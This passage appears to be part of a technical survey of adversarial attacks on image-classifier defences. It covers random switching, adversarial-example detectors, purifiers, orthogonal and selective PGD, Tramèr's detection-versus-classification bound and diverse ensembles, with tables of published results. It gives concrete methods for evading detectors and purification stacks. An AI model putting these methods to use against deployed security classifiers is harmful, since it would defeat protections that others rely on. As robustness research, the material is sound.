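Switching helps because, on the images counted in s, the attacker must guess which system will run and is right half the time. If η₁ and η₂ are both 60% and s is 20%, switching lowers the attacker's success rate to 50%. If a single altered image can fool both systems whenever each can be fooled separately, s is zero and the rate stays at 60%. When the systems differ in strength, switching is better than using the stronger one alone only if s is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂.

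Researchers studying random switching recognised this condition early. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argued for mixing two classifiers on the grounds that efficient attacks on one would not work on the other. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, called the desired property *differential immunity* and found only a weak level of it in practice. In their tests on handwritten digits, an attack built for one of three networks fooled that network 98.0% of the time and the other two 52.5% and 75.9%. Choosing among the three with equal probability would reduce that attack's success to 75.5%.

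Dbouk and Shanbhag agree that transfer makes a large s hard to achieve, but they found gains with adversarially trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a single small classifier had 42.0% robust accuracy. Switching among five that differed only in their random starting values raised this to 45.8%. Training each new classifier on attacks against the whole group raised it to 47.4%. Wang and colleagues measured limited transfer among adversarially trained classifiers, which leaves room for such gains. Their purifiers appear to leave less room, at least when the classifier is shared.

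Some designs switch purifiers to slow attackers who search by sending many queries. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this by randomly assigning purifiers from a pool to different patches of an image, which makes the system's answers less predictable. A transfer attacker sends no queries during the search, so the slowdown offers no protection if the finished image can already survive most purifiers in the pool.

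Switching purifiers at random can also help an attacker who keeps trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns of this for random defences in general. Suppose an image gets past only two of eight purifiers. A defender who always used one of the other six would stop it every time. If the defender instead picks one of the eight at random for each attempt, the image has a 25% chance of getting through on the first try and about a 94% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries.

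## Passing the detector and fooling the classifier at the same time

Most of the attacks on purifiers described so far only had to produce a wrong answer. With a detector, the image must also score no higher than the threshold τ. PGD moves in only one direction at each step, so the attacker has to combine the two goals, and combining them poorly can make a weak detector look strong.

### Why a weighted sum often fails

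Leaving the purifier aside for now, the simplest method is to put both goals into one number and let PGD raise it:

L(f(x′), y) − λ · d(x′)

The attacker's objective increases when the classifier's answer gets worse and when the detector's score falls. The weight λ sets how much the detector's score counts.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that λ is hard to choose. The attacker doesn't know in advance which range of values would work, and a value that suits the end of the search may be wrong at the start. If λ is too large, the search pushes the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. They call this *perturbation waste*, because the attack uses its perturbation budget on a goal it has already met.

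An invented example with two pixel values shows how narrow the useful range can be. Let a = (4, 0) be the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest, and b = (−1, 1) the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. The weighted sum moves the image along a + λb. For a step of 0.1 times that vector, the approximate effects are:

| λ | Direction | Classifier's loss | Detector's score |
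|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 10 | (−6, 10) | −2.4 | −1.6 |

Only values of λ between 2 and 4 make progress on both goals. With λ = 1 the attack becomes easier to detect, and with λ = 10 it corrects the classifier's answer. If a and b pointed in exactly opposite directions, no value of λ would help both goals, and one value would make the two cancel completely.

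Differences of scale cause similar trouble. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which checks whether two vision models agree about a picture, warns that the larger loss may dominate the gradients unless the attacker balances the two losses. In its tests, adding agreement to the attack's objective raised the agreement score from 0.34 to 0.52 but slightly reduced the damage to each model. The adaptive attack in *USAD* (2026) has no λ and subtracts the detector's statistic directly from the classifier's loss. If that statistic is comparatively small, such an attack may do little to evade the detector.

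### The detector as an extra class

Carlini and Wagner avoided a separate weight by treating the classifier and detector as a single classifier with one more class, "adversarial". Suppose the classifier gives raw scores Z₁ to Z_N for its N ordinary classes, and the detector's output D is positive when it flags an image. The combined scores are

Gᵢ = Zᵢ for the ordinary classes, and G_N₊₁ = (D + 1) · (largest Zᵢ).

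If the largest ordinary score is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and G chooses it. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and G chooses an ordinary class. This works as long as the largest ordinary score is positive. An attack that makes G choose a wrong ordinary class has therefore passed the detector and fooled the classifier. Multiplying by the largest score also keeps the extra class's score on roughly the same scale as the others.

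Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Three used a second neural network, three tested for unusual principal components, two applied other statistical tests, and two used blurring or randomness. The extra distortion needed to evade them varied. On MNIST, evading a detector built as a separate network raised the average distance from the original image from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, evading a detector that used the classifier's inner layers raised it from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

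The extra-class formula did not work against every detector. One detector used dropout, running the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of adversarial images when the attack used the combined function G. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to scale, because the detector measured variation in probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude. They then removed the detector's score from the attack and searched for images that many fixed random versions of the classifier would all give the same wrong label. This agreement also kept the variation low, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

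A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector was fairly good. It did make attacks harder. The average distance rose to 3.68 on MNIST, where people might begin to notice the changes, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where people still could not notice them.

### Stepping on one goal at a time

Another remedy is to work only on a goal that the attack has not yet met. In *selective* projected gradient descent, Bryniarski and colleagues use this rule:

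- while the classifier still gives the right answer, step along a;
- once it gives a wrong answer, step along b.

(In their tests the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, so the switch came when that label appeared.)

This removes λ, but the steps can undo each other. In the two-pixel example, a step of 0.1 along a raises the detector's score by 0.4, and a step of 0.1 along b then lowers the classifier's loss by 0.4.

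*Orthogonal* projected gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other goal:

a⊥ = a − (a·b / b·b) · b

b⊥ = b − (a·b / a·a) · a

Here a·b = (4 × −1) + (0 × 1) = −4, and b·b = 2. The first formula gives a⊥ = (4, 0) + 2 · (−1, 1) = (2, 2). A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the classifier's loss by 0.8 and leaves the detector's score unchanged. Once the classifier is wrong, the attacker uses b⊥ = (−1, 1) + ¼ · (4, 0) = (0, 1), which lowers the detector's score without affecting the loss. A weighted sum gives the same two directions at λ = 2 and λ = 4, so the method in effect sets a new λ at every step.

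Read in the usual notation, the formula printed by Bryniarski and colleagues projects the wrong gradient and would only rescale the step, but their description matches the version above. Even the correct version holds only for small steps, because both gradients change as the image changes. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, the projection is zero and gives no direction for the step.

Attacks also transfer better between models whose gradients are more closely aligned. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, placed purifiers at up to three points in a small digit classifier and attacked the version with all three. The success of those attacks on other arrangements of purifiers correlated with gradient alignment at 0.99 or higher. They suggest training models to have perpendicular gradients, which reduced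 the median transfer rate to about 17%, compared with about 92% for parallel gradients.

That helps against an attacker who can see only one of the models, but it shouldn't stop a joint attack, since perpendicular gradients let the attacker pursue either goal without hindering the other. Resisting one would require the gradients to oppose each other wherever the attacker might search.

Some defenders try to prove that an attack cannot achieve both goals. *KoALA* (2025) compares an image's internal features with known classes in two ways. It proves that, for images satisfying a certain inequality, no allowed attack can make the two comparisons agree on a label. The proof needs several assumptions and bounds changes to the features rather than the pixels, so it does not cover every image or every attack within a given pixel limit.

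### Four detectors that fell in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives attack success rates at a 5% false-positive rate and a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

| Detector | What it looks for | Earlier reported success | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | neuron patterns planted in training as bait | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
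| Dense Layer Analysis | unusual activity in the classifier's inner layers | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | disagreement with a second classifier that uses a transformed image | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, orthogonal descent made the classifier give every image the attacker's chosen wrong label, and the detectors flagged none of them. Even with thresholds strict enough to reject half of all harmless images, the attack succeeded 62% to 98% of the time.

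Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the steganalysis detector's original decision rule with a small neural network, so their result for that detector is mainly evidence about its features. Against Dense Layer Analysis, the orthogonal attack did much worse than the simpler selective one, which is a reason not to rely on one method. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage testers from applying either attack without thinking about the defence they are testing.

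Papers still vary in how they test defences. *GeoDetect* (2026) includes selective descent among its adaptive attacks, while *GraphRectify* (2026) uses four joint attacks that range from a single step to 100 iterations.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Rejecting an adversarial image sounds easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is limited. Suppose a defence that may reject inputs is robust on an image x at distance ε. It labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε. Anyone with this defence could build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

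1. Run the defence on the input x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, and the search moves at most another ε/2, so every image the search examines lies within ε of x, where the defence never gives a wrong label. The search always finds an image that the defence accepts, because x itself is in range and the defence accepts it.

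Suppose a defence is robust to changes of 8 levels, and an attacker with a budget of 4 raises a pixel from 120 to 124. The search covers 120 to 128, all within 8 levels of the original value.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, only 000 and 111 are valid. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The new classifier would be too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image and changes of up to four levels, the search may cover at least 10²⁹⁰⁰ images. The theorem is still informative because the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, limits robust classifiers.

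This gives readers a way to check claims about detectors. A detector's results imply a robust accuracy of at least

1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate).

Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes up to a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The most robust classifier known had 30% at that distance. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers reported such an advance.

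A claim of a large gain from detection therefore also implies a breakthrough in classification, and a weak attack is usually a more likely explanation for the gain. Most of the 14 had not faced adaptive attacks. The argument does not prove any particular claim false, since slow classifiers might be easier to make robust than fast ones.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε, though it may reject more harmless images. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best detector had 37% at 8/255. Letting a defence reject inputs seems to roughly double the perturbation it can withstand, which is useful but much less than many designers claimed. The same reasoning applies to a purifier-detector stack, because the stack as a whole either rejects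 an input or labels it.

### The attack on the whole stack

With a purifier in place, the attacker needs d(x′) ≤ τ and f(g(x′)) ≠ y. For a detector that scores the raw image, the two directions are

a = (1/N) · Σ Jᵢᵀ · ∇L(f(zᵢ), y), with zᵢ = gᵢ(x′)

b = −∇d(x′)

where gᵢ is the purifier's i-th random run and Jᵢ is the matching J(x) from the attacks on purifiers alone. The attacker computes a as in those attacks, with BPDA or exact gradients, and selective or orthogonal descent then combines it with b. The attacker works on the purified answer until it is wrong, lowers the detector's score, and keeps an image that meets both conditions.

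If the detector scores the purified image instead, its gradient must also pass through the purifier:

b = −(1/N) · Σ Jᵢᵀ · ∇d(zᵢ)

A bad approximation of Jᵢ now makes both directions inaccurate, so a tester can more easily mistake a failed search for a strong defence. A detector that measures reconstruction error causes the same problem wherever it is placed, because its score depends on the purifier's output.

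A detector on the raw image gives the attacker cleaner gradients and more freedom to evade it. Suppose a purifier averages two neighbouring pixels, and a detector on the raw image scores only the first pixel. Raising both by ε/2 changes the purified image but also raises the detector's score. The attacker can then lower the first pixel by ε/2 and raise the second by the same amount, which keeps the average at its raised value and returns the detector's score to its starting value. The attacker can therefore use changes that the purifier erases to evade a detector placed before the purifier, but not one placed after it.

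Randomness makes it harder to tell whether the attack has worked. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, detector scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1 over five runs average 0.38, which is below the threshold, yet the detector rejects the image in one of the five runs. When both layers depend on the same random draw, the attacker should count the runs in which the image both passes the detector and gets a wrong label, because separate averages don't show whether the two happen in the same runs.

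### A gate that decides how much to purify

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested a recent stack of this kind with its detector inside the attack loop. It protects classifiers that judge whether a speech recording is genuine or computer-generated, against an attacker who alters a fake so that it passes as genuine. The defence has three stages:

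1. A diffusion model purifies the recording lightly, and the defence measures how far the classifier's "genuine" score falls.
2. A gate flags the recording if the fall exceeds a threshold η, set from the falls seen with unattacked recordings.
3. The diffusion model purifies flagged recordings strongly. The others go to the classifier unchanged.

When attackers did not know about the defence, the gate flagged at least 90% of adversarial recordings for each of three classifiers. Kayhan and Yan report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the classifier accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings. PGD had raised this rate to 61.9% for the classifier AASIST. The defence reduced it to 4.3%, compared with 9.2% for a diffusion purifier that processes every recording the same way.

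The adaptive attack ran the full defence at every step, averaged over its randomness, and used BPDA with the simplest substitute.

| Result under the adaptive attack | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, no defence | 64.2% | 23.3% |
| Same purification for every recording | 26.7% | 14.2% |
| Gated purification | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| Best simple audio filter | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial recordings flagged by the gate | 33.3% | 34.2% |

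The gate flagged about a third of adversarial recordings, down from over 90%. Most of the unflagged recordings had score changes just below the threshold η, so they avoided strong purification. Kayhan and Yan call this the main way their defence fails, but note that having to stay below the threshold also restricts the attacker.

The gate's advantage over uniform purification is tiny here, at one or two recordings. The test used 120 fakes and 120 genuine recordings, so one recording of each kind amounts to 0.83 percentage points. The gate helps more clearly on unattacked recordings, where its equal error rates are 0.0% and 0.8%, compared with 2.5% and 4.2% for uniform purification.

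A stronger attack would probably do better. Suppose a recording must score at least T to pass as genuine, and its score may drop by at most η after light purification. The lightly purified copy must then score at least T − η. The attacker therefore has to fool the classifier on the raw recording and nearly fool it on the lightly purified copy, but does not have to survive the strong purification. Kayhan and Yan's attack did not directly try to nearly fool the classifier on the lightly purified copy, because its loss had no term for the gate. Selective or orthogonal descent with such a term would be an obvious next test.

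The search was also short, with 20 steps and 8 random samples per step. Kayhan and Yan had used 100 steps against RawGAT-ST with no defence. Computing time is much of the reason for the shorter search. At the speeds they report for AASIST, 160 runs of the defence, one after another, would take from about 16 minutes to over two hours per recording. They acknowledge that more steps or samples could weaken the defence further, so a determined attacker might do more damage than the table shows.

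### Training detectors on joint attacks

Defenders can respond by training the detector on the attacks meant to evade it. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) used a method called RADAR to train six detectors on images made with orthogonal descent, leaving the classifier unchanged. Before this training, the detectors recognised ordinary PGD images perfectly, but selective and orthogonal attacks fooled both detector and classifier 84% to 99% of the time on average. Afterwards, the averages fell to between 0% and 2%, at a budget of 16/255 and a 5% false-positive rate.

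The defence is probably weaker than these numbers suggest. The test attacks came from the same family as the training attacks, and attack success generally rose as the budget shrank, reaching 17% in some cases. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as better detection of larger changes. But any image allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the attacks at 16/255 must have missed images that worked at smaller budgets.

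Tramèr's check supports the same conclusion. For the ResNet-50 detector on CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was 5%, the classifier's ordinary error was 6.6%, and the reported attack success rate was zero. That implies a classifier with about 88% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255.

A related design did much worse in newer tests. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second copy of the classifier, the verifier, on attacks aimed at both networks. The stack rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's chosen label. The table shows how many successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, at a false-positive rate of about 5%.

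| Images | PGD, as in training | AutoAttack, then PGD against both networks | Attack limited by Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.3% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the training reduced the share of attacks that got past a verifier from 99.8% to 53.8%. Older detectors let through 97% to 100% of attacks designed for them. But the trained verifier still missed more than half of the attacks it had trained on, which is far short of RADAR's reported results.

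The last column partly reflects a change in the size of the attack, which was limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.0. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it about 1.7, while the same change moves an STL-10 image, at its usual 96 by 96 pixels, about 5.2. The limit is therefore comparatively tight for STL-10, which may explain why the verifier did better on STL-10.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that the robustness of malware detectors similarly depends on the training budget. When its best detector was trained on attacks at 2/255, attacks at 8/255 succeeded 70% of the time on average. Training at 8/255 reduced this to 9%.

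## Combined defences for image classifiers: which fell and which improved

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combined defences with full knowledge of each and beat them all. Success rates near 100% can't show whether combining the defences helped, so they also measured how far, on average, they had to alter an image to get it past the defence. A combination that doubles this distance makes the attack harder, even if it still succeeds.

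### Three combinations attacked in 2017

*Feature squeezing* uses two simple purifiers that its designers chose because they remove different things. One reduces the number of colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other is a median filter, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system runs the classifier on the original image and both simplified versions, and rejects the image if any two sets of class probabilities differ too much. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy at telling adversarial images from harmless ones when attackers were unaware of the defence.

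An *ensemble of specialists* for handwritten digits has one general classifier that recognises all ten digits and twenty specialists that each recognise only some of them. Each digit is covered by ten specialists. The system gives a confident answer only if those ten and the general classifier agree, on the theory that no attack can fool all eleven at once.

He et al. assembled the last combination themselves, from three detectors that nobody had designed to work together. One examines the image's pixels, another the classifier's inner layers, and the third its final hidden layer. The system rejects an image if any detector flags it.

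To beat the specialists, He and colleagues summed the losses of the eleven classifiers that had to agree. For the detectors, they used Carlini and Wagner's extra-class method, taking the highest of the three scores as the combined detector's output. The table gives Euclidean distances, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Combination | Images | Distance for the simpler system | Distance for the combination | Change |
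|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 3.86 (colour reduction alone) | 4.76 | +23% |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.945 (colour reduction alone) | 0.601 | −36% |
| Specialists | MNIST | 3.65 (one classifier, equally confident) | 3.87 | +6% |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 (no defence) | 0.18 | about +60% |

The percentages aren't comparable because their baselines differ. The detectors' 60%, which looks best, is measured against having no defence. He et al. report that fooling the three detectors together took barely more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone.

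The negative figure is odd, because beating colour reduction alone should never take much more distortion than beating the whole system. An image passes feature squeezing only if the classifier's outputs on all three versions nearly match, so an image that fools the classifier and passes will usually fool it after colour reduction too. The 0.945 is probably too high, because rounding colours leaves no useful gradient and the search relied on random restarts instead. The same problem makes the 23% on MNIST uncertain.

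He and colleagues call all these changes small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where a distance of 0.601 spread evenly over an image changes each value by under three levels out of 255. On MNIST, 4.76 comes to about 43 levels per pixel, which people would probably notice. The distance was 1.38 without any defence, so feature squeezing made digits much harder to attack, mostly through colour reduction. Colour reduction suits digits unusually well because they are already nearly black and white.

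He and colleagues tested whether attacks on one detector worked on the others. Images made to evade the pixel detector got past the inner-layer detector 43% of the time, and images made to evade the inner-layer detector got past the pixel detector 51% of the time. Both kinds got past the final-layer detector more than 90% of the time. The joint attack got past all three with changes nobody could see, whereas replaying only the single-detector attacks would have suggested that pairing the first two detectors stops about half of them.

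### The case for many diverse defences

In *Athena*, Ying Meng and colleagues (2020) argued that many weak defences can form a strong one if they differ enough. Each weak defence transforms the image in its own way, for example by rotating, shifting or denoising it, and then classifies the result. Athena combines these classifications. The tests covered attackers with no, partial and full knowledge of the defence.

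*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a sound but limited mathematical argument for taking a majority vote among models that fit the data about equally well. If the models fail independently on an attacked image, and each is right more often than not, the chance that the vote is wrong falls exponentially as the number of models grows. A further theorem allows weak correlation between the models' failures.

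However, the argument is based on an attack on the single best model and how many of the others that attack also fools. An attacker who knows about the vote would optimise against all the models together, as He and colleagues did with the specialists. Even if the models are independent under the first attack, they may not be under this one.

Attacks made against other models can still fool an ensemble that decides by majority vote. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detection, these transferred attacks succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote. Averaging the models' probabilities lowered this to 55%, and training another model to combine their answers lowered it to 52%. Network traffic is a different problem from images, so these results may not carry over to image classifiers.

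### One purifier on top of another

*AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) reported gains from using two purifiers in series. The paper's own purifier uses a detector, a small network trained to tell adversarial images from clean ones. It adjusts each incoming image in several small steps to lower the detector's estimate that the image is adversarial. The other purifier, PixelDefend, moves images towards those to which a generative model assigns high probability. Hwang and colleagues attribute the gains to this difference, since AID-Purifier may move an image into regions that PixelDefend would avoid.

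The table gives robust accuracy under the worst of four attacks. For attacks that limit how much each pixel can change, the budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

| Classifier | No purifier | PixelDefend | AID-Purifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 1.4% | 35.8% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 54.8% | 52.7% | 55.1% |
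| Adversarially trained, SVHN | 22.6% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 64.4% |

The second purifier helps a lot on SVHN but barely helps the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. It also lowers accuracy on harmless images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 95.4% of them correctly by itself, 85.5% with PixelDefend and 76.3% with both purifiers.

These attackers knew the classifier but did not account for the purifiers. Hwang and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for their detector network by subtracting a weighted detector loss from the classifier's loss. Attacks that use this kind of weighted sum often fail against detectors, and this one did no more damage than the attack that ignored the purifier.

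Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked AID-Purifier directly in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, using BPDA and a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Images | Classifier alone | With AID-Purifier, attacker unaware | With AID-Purifier, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
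| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On the first two datasets, the purifier appeared to help against the unaware attacker but hurt against the informed one. It did help on SVHN, but the classifier there was poor. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% without a purifier.

They did not test AID-Purifier together with PixelDefend, so the pair may still have some advantage. But the gains reported for the pair come mainly from tests against attackers who ignored both defences. On CIFAR-10, that kind of test was wrong even about whether AID-Purifier alone helped or hurt.

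### Layers that weakened a robust classifier

AID-Purifier was one of nine defences in Croce and colleagues' study. All nine run extra optimisation on each input to change either the image or the model before classification. The table shows six of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| What the added layer does | Reported | Re-tested | Same classifier without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls internal features towards stable points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
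| Moves the image away from every label at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Makes the classifier surer of its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Adding any one of four layers left a robust classifier slightly weaker. Differences of one or two points are small in tests on about 1,000 images, especially as the attacks with and without the layer weren't always the same, so it is safer to conclude that most of these layers gave no benefit. AID-Purifier's drop of 5.5 points is harder to dismiss. The denoising layer did help, but it was added to an ordinary classifier with no robustness, and the result was well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

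The layer that changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its first answer is the clearest example of *gradient masking*, in which a defence stops the gradient from pointing towards adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. Apart from rare rounding errors, the layer can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Its designers still measured 79.2% robust accuracy, because near-total confidence flattens the loss that attacks try to increase. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the final label, and it worked equally well with and without the layer.

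A default in the testing tool AutoAttack inflated some of the other figures. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original. Testers who ran it on a robust classifier and transferred the results to the defended version were therefore testing the defence mostly on unaltered images. The stable-points layer scored 60.9% this way, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also transferred the altered images from failed attacks.

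### Training classifiers to fail differently

Instead of hoping that the members of an ensemble differ, a designer can train them to. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, describe four ways of doing this:

- *ADP* makes the members disagree about the wrong labels. Suppose two classifiers both give a picture an 80% chance of being a cat. ADP rewards them if one puts the remaining 20% on "dog" and the other on "truck".
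- *GAL* penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions.
- *TRS* does the same and also makes each member's loss smoother, so that gradients which differ at the original image will still differ nearby.
- *DVERGE* trains each member on adversarial examples made against another member, which targets transfer directly.

Suppose an ensemble has M linear classifiers whose gradients all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and an attacker must move each score by an amount m. The shortest change that does so has length m·√M. Fooling all eight members of an ensemble then takes about 2.8 times the distance needed to fool one, and fooling five of the eight takes about 2.2 times. That would be a real gain, though attackers could still overcome it.

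By this measure, having to fool eleven specialists should have multiplied the distance by about 3.3, but He and colleagues measured an increase of 6%. Real networks aren't linear, but a gap this large suggests that the specialists were sensitive to much the same changes.

### How the diverse ensembles fell

Tramèr and colleagues included three ensembles among their thirteen broken defences, and none of the three required a new kind of attack.

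ADP's designers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255. Their attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel value starting from the original image could just reach the edge of the budget if it never changed direction, and one that started at the wrong edge could get back only to the middle. Tramèr and colleagues made the attack stronger a little at a time:

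| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| As ADP's designers ran it | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

The other attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications. PGD starts at or near the original and moves away from it, so the two attacks tend to get stuck in different places.

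*EMPIR* takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Its designers reported 13.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the networks' average probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of 0.031. An attack only has to fool two of the three networks, so the average isn't the right target, but it worked well enough that they stopped there.

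Another ensemble used error-correcting codes. Each member answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the system picks the class whose list of answers fits best, so a few wrong answers should not change the result. Its designers reported 57% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure is implausible, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can sort identical images into ten classes with 40% accuracy. The attack was failing because the code computed logarithms in a numerically unstable way. Removing those steps and using a better loss brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated attempts aimed at each wrong label brought it below 5%.

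Yu and colleagues found, more generally, that when an ensemble's members have deliberately different gradients, the gradients can partly cancel when added together. Their attack, also called MORA, gives more weight to members with more influence on the ensemble's answer and stops targeting members it has already fooled. It needed at most 31 steps to match what AutoAttack's losses achieved in 500.

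They tested three ways of combining the ensemble members' answers. The table gives results for ensembles of eight at a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The earlier estimates are for averaged probabilities.

| Training | Earlier estimate | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote | Summed raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 20.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| GAL | 56.3% | 27.4% | 20.2% | 30.7% |
| TRS | 23.6% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 18.2% |
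| DVERGE | 59.6% | 55.6% | 46.1% | 60.5% |

An attacker has to fool about half the members to beat a vote, so voting might seem the safest method. When probabilities are averaged instead, fooling a minority can be enough. If two of five members are 98% sure a cat is a dog, and the other three are only 55% sure it is a cat, the average favours "dog" by 66% to 34%. Yu and colleagues found that fooling three of eight members was usually enough when probabilities were averaged, and two when raw scores were summed.

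Yet voting was the least robust method for three of the four kinds of training, probably because a vote ignores confidence. The attacker only needs to push enough members just past the point where their labels change, and members that still have high confidence in the correct label can't offset those changes. The number of members an attack must fool is therefore a poor measure of how hard the attack is.

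### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A single network can also serve as an ensemble, with its layers as the members. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, noticed that when an attack makes a network's last layer represent a car as a tortoise, the middle layers still represent it as a car. They trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions. The network also receives each image as a set of noisy copies at different resolutions.

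Their rule for combining the layers' answers, *CrossMax*, should stop any one layer from dominating. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then takes each class's highest adjusted score across the layers and subtracts it from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is its third-highest adjusted score across the layers.

The defence seemed more credible than most. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72% without adversarial training, and AutoAttack had failed to break it. When an attacker started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", the result looked a little like a cat, as researchers had previously seen with robust models.

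In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its released code and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
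| The same, averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

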